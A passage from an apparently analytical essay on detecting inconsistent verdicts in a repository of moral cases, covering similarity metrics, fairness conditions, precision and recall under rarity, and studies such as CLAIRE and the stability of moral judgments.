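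The additions also changed how many features the models listed, even though the overall content stayed similar. One extra item slightly lowers the score in a search by shared features, but it can change the result of the a fortiori rule. For example, a model might list "the son is a minor" as a reason for "acceptable" in case 1 but leave it out of case 4, where he is also 15. Case 1 then seems to have a reason that case 4 lacks, so neither case forces a verdict on the other, and the rule misses a conflict between two descriptions of the same situation. It would be safer to give the model a fixed list and ask about each feature in turn, although this can't reveal features that aren't on the list.

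A fixed list also keeps feature names consistent. Case 1 mentions "signs of blackmail" and case 3 mentions "hints of extortion". If the model names features freely, someone has to decide whether these are the same feature, which is the original similarity problem on a smaller scale.

### The argument that no metric is morally neutral

One might hope to find a metric that simply measures how alike two cases are and leaves the moral questions for later. There is a short argument that this is impossible:

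1. Any two cases are alike in countless ways and unlike in countless ways.
2. A metric has to select some of these ways and give them weights.
3. Which likenesses are reasons to give two cases the same verdict is a moral question.
4. So any metric used to find conflicts builds in an answer to a moral question.

*Seven Strictures on Similarity* (Goodman, 1972) gives an extreme defence of the claim about countless likenesses by treating every group of things as a property that its members share. The six family cases form 63 such groups, from single cases up to all six together. Any two cases appear together in exactly 16 of them, because each of the other four cases can be either in the group or out of it (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16). By this count all pairs are equally alike, so cases 1 and 4 are no more alike than cases 1 and 2.

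"Being case 1, case 4 or case 6" does not seem like a real respect in which things are alike. If only natural or important properties count, some pairs are more alike than others, but Goodman argues that importance changes with context and interest. At an airport, a passenger compares suitcases by owner and destination, while the pilot compares them by weight. Avoiding the absurd count this way therefore requires a judgment of importance, which for a moral repository means moral importance.

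The effect of weights is easy to calculate. Suppose a metric looks at only three features of a case: who reads (a mother or a guardian), what they read (messages or a diary) and why (blackmail or curiosity). The similarity of two cases is the total weight of the features on which they match, and the weights add up to 1. Cases 1 and 2 match on everything except the motive, and cases 1 and 3 match only on the motive. If w is the weight of the motive, then

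> s(1, 2) = 1 − w and s(1, 3) = w

With equal weights, cases 1 and 2 score 0.67 and cases 1 and 3 score 0.33. If the motive gets a weight of 0.6, the scores become 0.4 and 0.6. Case 1 is more similar to case 3 than to case 2 exactly when the motive's weight is greater than the other two features' weights combined. An embedding has no such visible weights, but its similarity scores still rank one pair above the other.

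The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning* (2001) that this ranking is a moral matter. He imagines an airline that fires a copilot for refusing to fly a plane that the copilot believes to be unsafe. In earlier cases, the courts have protected employees who refused to commit a crime, but have let a bank fire someone for reporting possible breaches of regulations. Both precedents resemble the new case in some ways. One principle that fits them is that employers may not fire people for reasonably judging that something is necessary to save lives, which favours the copilot. Another is that employers may fire people who refuse a reasonable, job-related order, unless the order is to commit a crime, which favours the airline. According to Sunstein, one can't choose between these principles by counting similarities. One has to ask which principle is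 better, and the answer determines which precedent is closer.

Sunstein (2021), in *Analogical Reasoning*, describes finding the principle as the crucial and most difficult step in an analogy. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes that past decisions may support several rules equally, in which case a judge chooses among them by considering justice or policy. Whether a diary is relevantly like a phone depends on such a principle.

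The developers of a general embedding model trained it on paraphrases and search queries, and made no moral judgment about diaries. But a maintainer who uses it to report only the pairs above a threshold treats the differences that lower the score as reasons for different verdicts, whether or not anyone has thought about them. Using a language model to judge similarity does not avoid this. Sauter and Schirmer found that they could steer how strongly models respond to factors such as family ties by changing the models' internal activations, so somebody could also choose how much such factors count.

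A metric can depend on moral judgments without being arbitrary, which also weakens the conclusion. Sunstein accepts that a precedent sometimes settles a new case because no plausible principle separates the two cases. If an employer may not fire someone for helping the authorities investigate drug use, the same surely holds for helping them investigate tax fraud. Pair 1–4 is like this, since any sensible metric should treat its two cases as alike. People with different moral views can agree about many such pairs, and the choice of metric matters most for pairs like 1–3.

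*Seven Strictures on Similarity* also argues that once someone states the respect in which two things are alike, the word "alike" adds nothing. Saying that cases 1 and 3 are similar in involving blackmail means only that both involve blackmail. This is a reason to show reviewers a pair's shared and differing features along with any score, since they can argue about the features but can do little with a score of 0.7 alone.

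### A fairness condition that leaves the metric open

Computer scientists met the same problem when they tried to define fair treatment. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require a program that classifies people, for example for credit offers, to treat similar people similarly. Their condition is

> D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and d(x, y) is the distance between them, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 when they are alike in every way that matters for the task. M is the program, which may decide partly at random, so Mx is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible outcomes for person x. D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. With two outcomes, D is the difference between the two sets' probabilities for either outcome.

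The same formula can test a moral judge. Suppose a language model calls case 1 "acceptable" in 90 per cent of runs and case 2 in 20 per cent, so D is 0.7. If distance is 1 minus similarity, the general embeddings in the table put the two cases 0.1 apart, and the model badly violates the condition. The moral embeddings put them 0.8 apart, so the same model with the same verdicts satisfies it.

Stored labels fit this condition less well. If one case is always "acceptable" and the other always "wrong", D is 1, so the pair violates the condition unless the cases are at the maximum distance. A repository with plain labels therefore needs a threshold. Ratings can use a more general version of the condition, which *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) describes, with one metric for the people and another for the outcomes. The closer two cases are, the smaller the difference in ratings that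 counts as a conflict. For example, if the distance between two ratings from 1 to 5 is their difference divided by 4, then for two cases at a distance of 0.3, ratings of 2 and 5 would conflict because they are 0.75 apart, but ratings of 3 and 4 would not because they are only 0.25 apart.

Dwork and colleagues do not supply the metric d. They say that one of the most challenging parts of their approach is justifying the assumption that such a metric is available, and that in practice it will be society's best current approximation to the truth. They want the metric to be public and open to revision, and they expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organization to propose it. This fits the argument above, because if the metric contains a moral judgment, people should be able to see who made it and challenge it.

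### Three ways to choose a metric

A maintainer could ask people how alike pairs of cases are and train a metric on their answers. Dwork and colleagues discuss a version of this in which a panel of experts knows the right distances, and the aim is to learn, from few questions, a metric that is never wrong by more than a factor C. Even with such a metric, if C = 2, a pair that the experts would put at 0.2 could get any distance from 0.1 to 0.4. If cases closer than 0.3 count as alike, the search might or might not report that pair.

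*Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) shows that a small random sample of distances can be enough for the weaker guarantee that a program treats similar *groups* of people similarly. This would help detect whether a repository is harsher on guardians than on mothers overall. It is less useful for finding individual conflicts such as 1–3, because one pair can violate the condition without changing the averages much.

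Human ratings do not make a metric neutral either. Raters asked "How similar are these stories?" may compare the plots, while those asked "Is there any reason to judge these cases differently?" have to give a moral opinion. Goodman says that laboratory measurements of similarity "create rather than reflect" a standard, even for simple qualities such as colours and musical pitch. Schauer and Spellman (2017), in *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, argue that the similarities people perceive depend on their knowledge, training and experience. A metric learned from ratings therefore reflects the particular group of people who gave them. That can be acceptable if the maintainer asks the moral question openly and records who answered it.

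**Several metrics at once.** In the table, at least three of the four metrics flag each of the pairs 1–3, 1–4 and 1–5, while only one flags each false alarm. Reporting only pairs flagged by at least three metrics would therefore catch every real conflict here and no false alarms. But the metrics are not independent, because shared features and the a fortiori rule use the same lists of reasons. If someone adds "diary" to the features of case 3, its shared-feature score with case 1 falls from 1 to 0.67 and the a fortiori rule no longer applies, so neither metric flags the pair.

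Comparing the lists is more useful for seeing where the metrics disagree. When two cases are far apart in wording but their recorded reasons match, as with 1–3, a reviewer knows to check whether the wording differs because of something that matters. The maintainer should therefore keep every pair that any metric reports, even though this produces more false alarms, and use the number of metrics that report a pair only to decide which pairs to read first.

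A maintainer could also build a metric from a list of key dimensions chosen by experts, like the one Feng and colleagues' legal experts identified. If Schauer and Spellman are right about training, such a list reflects the experts' profession. A family lawyer might list custody and the child's age, while a therapist might list trust between mother and son, and the two lists would produce different conflicts. The a fortiori rule suits such lists well because it doesn't need weights for the dimensions.

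This seems the best of the three options for the final check, mainly because people can see the list and dispute it. General embeddings can still gather the candidates, as long as nobody treats a low similarity score as evidence that two cases differ in a way that matters.

### Learning the metric from the verdicts

Training the metric on the verdicts already in the repository would cause the search to miss conflicts. Cases with the same verdict would count as matches and cases with opposed verdicts as non-matches, and the program would learn which features matter without any extra ratings. But training would push the two cases in a conflict apart because their verdicts differ, and the search would then find them not similar enough to conflict.

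For example, training the three-feature metric pushes down the similarity of cases 1 and 2, which is 1 − w, and of cases 1 and 3, which is w. These add up to 1, so they can't both be very low, and w = 0.5 is a natural compromise. Both pairs then score 0.5, and a search with a threshold of 0.8 reports neither. That is correct for cases 1 and 2, where the motive justifies the different verdicts, but it misses a conflict between cases 1 and 3 if a diary is like a phone. The program can't determine from the verdicts alone which difference is justified and which is an inconsistency.

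Cases 1 and 4 match on all three features, so they score 1 whatever the weights are, and the search still finds them. An embedding model doesn't guarantee this, because it uses every word of the text. With enough training, it could separate the two cases just because one begins with "Worried by signs". A more flexible metric can therefore hide more conflicts by scoring the cases as dissimilar.

Park and colleagues' model is the closest existing example. Its labels are virtues and vices instead of verdicts, but its training was designed to push opposites such as care and harm apart. Suppose the people labelling the family cases thought the guardian in case 3 had betrayed the girl's trust, and so labelled the case "betrayal" instead of "care". Its similarity score with case 1 would drop from 0.75 to about 0.20, and the search would miss the pair because of the judgment it was supposed to check.

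If most of a thousand verdicts are sound, a program could learn from them which features matter, for example that motives usually make a difference and the colour of the phone does not. One way to reduce the circularity is to split the repository into ten parts, train a metric on nine, and use it only to compare the cases in the tenth with the rest. An odd verdict in the tenth part then doesn't influence the metric that checks it, so isolated mistakes are easier to find.

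Splitting does not help when the same inconsistency runs through the whole collection. If a repository consistently condemns fathers for reading their children's messages and excuses mothers, a program trained on any part of it will learn that the parent's sex matters and place otherwise identical cases far apart. Removing the words "father" and "mother" may not be enough. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* gives the example of postcodes, which can reveal a person's ethnicity even after it has been deleted from the data, and details of a family's routine could reveal a parent's sex in the same way. The survey also describes a definition of similarity that suits this problem, under which a person counts as similar to a version of themselves with only the protected attribute changed. A maintainer can apply it by rewriting a sample of cases with the parent's sex reversed and measuring the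 distance between each original and its rewrite. If the distance is large, the metric treats the parent's sex as a relevant difference.

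## Measuring false alarms and missed conflicts

If two methods produce different lists of conflicts, a maintainer can choose between them only by estimating how many errors each makes. This is difficult because real conflicts are rare and nobody has a complete list of them.

### Precision, recall and AUROC

False alarms lower precision (the share of reported pairs that are real conflicts), and missed conflicts lower recall (the share of real conflicts that the method reports). In the comparison of four metrics on the family cases, general embeddings with a threshold of 0.8 reported four pairs. If a diary is relevantly like a phone, two of those four were real conflicts, so precision was 50 per cent. The family cases contained three real conflicts in all, so recall was 67 per cent.

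Both numbers change with the threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the quality of the scores without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen conflict scores higher than a randomly chosen non-conflict, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing (*Peeking Inside LLMs*, 2026). Among the family cases, the three conflicts had embedding scores of 0.70, 0.88 and 0.94, and the two justified distinctions had 0.82 and 0.90. The conflict scores higher in three of the six comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.5.

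### Why rarity matters

A thousand cases make 499,500 pairs. Suppose that 500 of these are real conflicts, and that a detector correctly classifies 95 per cent of conflicts and 95 per cent of non-conflicts. It finds 475 conflicts and misses 25, but it also reports 5 per cent of the other 499,000 pairs, or 24,950 false alarms. Its precision is 475/25,425, or 1.9 per cent, so a reviewer has to read more than fifty reports on average to find one real conflict.

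More generally, if a share π of all pairs are conflicts, r is the recall and f is the share of non-conflicts that the detector reports, then

> precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Here π is 0.001, so f would have to fall from 5 per cent to just under 0.1 per cent for even half of the reports to be real.

Other common measures hide this problem. A detector that never reports a conflict still classifies 99.9 per cent of the pairs correctly. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare conflicts are, which makes it useful for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how much of a reviewer's time they will waste. If the scores of conflicts and non-conflicts follow bell curves of equal width, the detector in this example has an AUROC of 0.99.

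### What a filter gains and loses

The usual remedy is to discard most non-conflicts before running the detector. The table shows results for the same detector after two filters. The first keeps only pairs with opposed verdicts, with cases assumed to be split evenly between two labels. The second keeps the 10,000 most similar of those pairs, which are assumed to include 400 of the 500 conflicts.

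| | All pairs | Opposed verdicts | Opposed and similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs checked | 499,500 | 250,000 | 10,000 |
| Conflicts among them | 500 | 500 | 400 |
| Conflicts reported | 475 | 475 | 380 |
| False alarms | 24,950 | 12,475 | 480 |
| Precision | 1.9% | 3.7% | 44% |
| Recall | 95% | 95% | 76% |

Filtering by verdict loses no conflicts, because the definition of a conflict requires incompatible verdicts. The similarity filter raises precision far more, but it discards 100 conflicts before they reach the detector. The recall of the whole search is the product of the recall of its stages, here 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, so even a perfect detector could not raise it above 0.8.

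Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) give a real example of such a loss in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*. They searched the OpenAI Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, for rules that conflict in some situation. Its 405 rules form over 80,000 pairs, so they gave a language model small groups of rules to check. Using the same checking procedure, they found one confirmed conflict when they grouped the rules by section and five when they grouped them by topic across sections. One of the five was between a rule against changing parts of a text that the user didn't ask to change and a rule that code should run without errors. If a user asks only for comments to be added to broken code, the model cannot follow both.

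The 44 per cent precision in the table is probably too high. It is correct only if the detector still wrongly reports just 5 per cent of non-conflicts after the filter, but the filter has removed the easy ones. Many of those left will be like cases 1 and 2, which share nearly everything except the motive.

### Contradictions in Wikipedia

The closest large-scale evidence on these error rates comes from Wikipedia. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) presents CLAIRE, a system that takes one fact at a time and searches English Wikipedia for anything that contradicts it. Unlike the two-stage tools described so far, CLAIRE alternates between searching and verifying, so the passages it finds can guide the next search. It can also look up how two people or things with similar names differ, or use a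 language model to explain a technical term. It then gives the fact an inconsistency score from 0 to 1 for a person to review.

Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 facts sampled at random from Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of these contradicted something else in the encyclopedia. Precision was therefore 52 per cent, and the estimated share of contradicted facts is 23/700, or 3.3 per cent. They call this share a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed contradictions among the other 656 facts, but the sample is small, and their 99 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 5.0 per cent. The experiment doesn't measure recall. For example, if 13 of the 656 unflagged facts were also contradicted, recall would be 23/36, or 64 per cent.

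To compare systems, the team built a test set with a much higher share of contradictions. They started with 89,300 facts and kept those for which a simple search found apparently contradictory evidence. After further checks, 955 facts remained, about a third of them contradicted. On the half reserved for testing, CLAIRE had the best AUROC, 75.1 per cent, meaning it scored a contradicted fact above a consistent one about three times in four. Searching once and then verifying gave 73.0 per cent, so alternating between searching and verifying helped only a little. Part of that gain may have arisen because the annotators saw CLAIRE's findings when they labelled the facts.

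CLAIRE's accuracy and F1 score on the test set imply that it wrongly flagged about 119 of the 282 consistent facts, or 42 per cent. In the random sample, it wrongly flagged only 21 of nearly 700 facts, or 3 per cent. The difference is probably mostly because the facts in the test set were selected for already looking contradictory. If the detector in the table above had a false-alarm rate of 42 per cent on the filtered pairs, it would raise about 4,000 false alarms instead of 480, and its precision would drop from 44 to 9 per cent. An error rate measured on random pairs therefore can't be used to predict how a detector will do on filtered ones.

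CLAIRE also helped people find contradictions faster. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent half an hour on one article with a browser extension that highlighted suspicious claims, and half an hour on another article with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7 per cent more inconsistencies per hour with the extension. This is encouraging, but the group was small, and the researchers had chosen articles they knew contained several inconsistencies. On ordinary articles, the editors would have spent more time on false alarms.

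### What carries over to moral verdicts

Some of this should apply to a case repository. A system could use what it learns from comparing two cases to search for a third, and people can review a ranked list of suspicious pairs faster than they can search for conflicts themselves. The warning about filtered test sets applies too.

The accuracy figures are less likely to carry over, because many facts in Wikipedia are about the same object and can contradict each other outright. One article gives the architect Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, and another says he was born in 1902, which would make him 33 or 34. An editor can check the original sources to find out which is wrong. More than half of the contradictions in the test set were numerical. In a case repository, the two verdicts are about different events, and there is no record an editor can check to find out which is wrong.

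All the systems tested often confused different people with the same name. In a repository of moral cases, two cases normally involve different people, and the question is whether any difference between those people matters.

On Wikipedia, one passage is enough to prove a contradiction. Semnani and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of reading can prove that a fact has none, although their annotators read an average of 21 passages for each fact they labelled consistent. With moral verdicts, reviewers can't prove that a pair conflicts, because one relevant difference between the cases is enough to show that it doesn't, and they may have missed one. Precision and recall are therefore measured against pairs that reviewers have judged to be conflicts, using some view of which similarities matter.

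The search of the Model Spec is closer to a search of moral verdicts because it compared norms. When Xie and colleagues asked a language model to report inconsistencies in each group of rules, it reported 221, of which reviewers confirmed 3, or 1.4 per cent. They then required each report to describe a concrete situation in which both rules apply, argue that no response could satisfy both, and explain why nothing else in the document resolves the clash. This left 13 reports, of which reviewers confirmed 5, or 38.5 per cent. The same requirements could be used for moral cases, and each report could also be required to list the differences between the two cases and explain why none of them justifies different verdicts. The researchers did not measure recall, so nobody knows how many conflicts both searches missed.

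The count of five confirmed conflicts depends on how a conflict is defined. In one of the five, a user who has put a child at risk asks the assistant to say that she isn't a bad mother. One rule says that the assistant *may* follow norms of politeness to avoid making worries about self-image worse, and another says that it should not flatter the user. The researchers define an inconsistency as a situation in which no behaviour satisfies both rules, but the assistant could satisfy both here by not offering the reassurance. Read strictly, their definition would exclude this case and lower precision to 4 out of 13, or 31 per cent. Precision stays at 5 out of 13 if a permission counts as conflicting with a prohibition.

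### When the same person judges the same case twice

Language models sometimes change their verdict when asked about the same text again, and people do too. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas about killing one person to save several others, then asked them again six to eight days later. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". The researchers changed the characters' names the second time to make the repetition less obvious. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. Participants changed 49 per cent of their ratings, and 14 per cent of ratings crossed the midpoint. The rate of crossing ranged from 8 per cent for a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs to 20 per cent for someone who could divert poisonous gas towards a single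 worker.

Most of these changes do not seem to have come from further thought. In a third round a week later, people who had changed a rating were more likely to change it again, which would be odd if they had settled on a better view. Only about a fifth of the reversals came from participants who said that thinking or discussion had changed their mind. Some of the instability may be measurement error, for instance if people take invented dilemmas in an online survey less seriously than real decisions.

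People change their moral verdicts more often in difficult cases. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues repeatedly asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 52 people, participants gave their usual answer over 99 per cent of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the choice, but only 86 to 88 per cent when opinion was divided. Answers changed most often when the two patients seemed about equally deserving by the participant's own standards. Haste does not seem to be the cause, since people took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice.

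In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 404 people, who changed their answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time, again more often when a choice involved more trade-offs. Some people relied on fewer features of the patients in later sessions. This could mean that they were getting tired or had worked out what they cared about, and it's impossible to tell which from the choices alone.

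These results make two opposed single verdicts weaker evidence that a person's settled views of two cases differ. Suppose a repository has 1,000 pairs of cases that differ only in wording. One person judged each case once, and that person's settled views of the two cases differ in 50 pairs. If two single verdicts based on the same settled view are opposed 14 per cent of the time, 133 of the other 950 pairs will have opposed verdicts by accident. About 43 of the 50 will also have opposed verdicts, so only 43 of the 176 apparent conflicts, or 24 per cent, reflect a settled difference.

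None of the 176 pairs is a false alarm, because all of them would still give users inconsistent guidance and no relevant difference between the cases justifies the conflicting verdicts. But in three quarters of the pairs, the person does not hold an inconsistent view. An evaluation should count these unstable pairs separately, because a detector that reports them is working correctly.

### Planting conflicts

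The easiest way to estimate recall is to plant conflicts in a copy of the repository and count how many the method finds. A maintainer can reword a case and reverse its verdict, as in case 4, or add another reason for the original verdict and then reverse the verdict, as in case 5. Replacing the phone in the story with a diary makes the test harder. The maintainer should also plant pairs with a justified distinction, such as cases 1 and 2, to measure false alarms on difficult pairs.

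The weakness of this method is that the result depends heavily on which conflicts are planted. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, planted three kinds of errors in legal citations and asked language models whether the cited text supported the claim. In court opinions, the models caught 95 to 100 per cent of the errors when the citation pointed to an unrelated case, 74 to 93 per cent when it pointed to another case cited nearby, and 37 to 61 per cent when it pointed to the wrong page of the right case. A maintainer who planted only crude conflicts could believe that a method finds nearly all conflicts when it misses half of the subtle ones.

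Recall on planted errors is also misleading without a count of false alarms. GPT-4o caught 61 per cent of the wrong pages in Verma's court opinions, the highest share, but it also flagged 35 per cent of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37 per cent, the lowest share, but flagged only 4 per cent of the valid citations.

Text used to test a detector may contain conflicts besides the planted ones. Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (2025) had experts insert inconsistencies into long professional documents, and GPT-5 found 64 per cent of them. They also ran it on 50 research papers in which nobody had planted anything, and judged 136 of its 196 suggestions to be legitimate. An evaluation that treated the original text as clean would have counted all 196 as false alarms. Results also vary with the material. According to Kensho's *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies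 within documents?*, the newer GPT-5.5 finds 76 per cent on average, but its score ranges from 60 per cent for bond disclosures to 92 per cent for one series of reports. Someone therefore has to review the reported pairs that nobody planted, and a score from one repository may not apply to another.

### Sampling the pairs that the method did not report

Planted conflicts show only whether a method finds the kinds of conflict that the maintainer thought of. To find other kinds, reviewers can read a random sample of the pairs that the method did not report, but the rarity of conflicts is again a problem. In the last column of the table, the search misses 120 conflicts among 498,640 unreported pairs, or about one in 4,200. A random sample of 1,000 of these pairs would have a 79 per cent chance of containing no conflicts.

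Finding no conflicts in such a sample is weak evidence that few were missed. If reviewers find none in n random pairs, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true share of conflicts is below about 3/n. With a sample of 1,000 pairs, nearly 1,500 conflicts could still have been missed, so if 380 were found, recall could be anywhere from 20 to 100 per cent.

Sampling only pairs with opposed verdicts roughly halves that upper limit without adding any review work. Reviewers can also sample more heavily where missed conflicts are likely, for example among pairs just below the similarity threshold or pairs that share a recorded reason. They then weight the results, so if they read one in ten pairs from a group, each conflict they find there counts as ten. This makes better use of their time, but it gives the least information about pairs that score as dissimilar on every metric, which is where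 the search is most likely to miss conflicts.

### Reviewing pairs without the verdicts

Several reviewers should judge independently whether two cases are relevantly alike, and like Liga and colleagues' annotators, they should do so before seeing any verdicts. They would read both descriptions and list any difference that could justify different verdicts. The maintainer should mix in pairs with matching verdicts, so that reviewers can't assume that every pair they're given has opposed verdicts. Reviewers also shouldn't see the detector's argument for a conflict until they have answered, since it might persuade them.

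This procedure has several weaknesses. A description that says the mother "snooped" reveals the verdict, and reviewers with similar backgrounds may all overlook the same difference. The procedure is also slow. The annotators Semnani and colleagues recruited took 6.5 minutes per fact, even with the evidence in front of them. At that speed, three reviewers would need about 280 hours in total for the 860 reports in the last column of the table.

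High agreement between reviewers can be misleading too. If two people each call a random 5 per cent of pairs alike, they will agree on 90.5 per cent of pairs by chance. Standard corrections for chance can make agreement look too low when one answer is much more common. Three legal analysts checked ten of Verma's citations from legal briefs and all gave the same answer on eight of them, yet Fleiss' kappa, a common measure of agreement, was slightly below zero. Publishing the rate of agreement on pairs that at least one reviewer called alike is more informative.

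### Repeating the verdicts

Before confirming a conflict, the maintainer should collect each verdict again, ideally from the same people on several days. In the example with 1,000 reworded pairs, using the most common of five verdicts on each case would reduce accidental conflicts from 133 to about 7, if every case were equally unstable and the repeated answers were independent.

Neither assumption is quite true. People may remember their earlier answer and repeat it, which makes them look more stable than they are. Asking the question repeatedly helps least with close calls, where answers are least stable. If someone would call a case "acceptable" 60 per cent of the time and "wrong" otherwise, the majority of five answers will be "wrong" 32 per cent of the time. Such cases need a third label, such as "unsettled".

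The repeated question must also have the same form as the original. Landy, Lemli and colleagues, in *Moral preference reversals*, found in six studies with 719 people that the way researchers ask can change which of two actions people judge to be more moral. If people first rated each case alone and later compared two cases side by side, a change in their verdicts may be due to the new question. A lasting change of view can also look like instability, as the kidney studies show, so it is worth asking people for their reasons each time.
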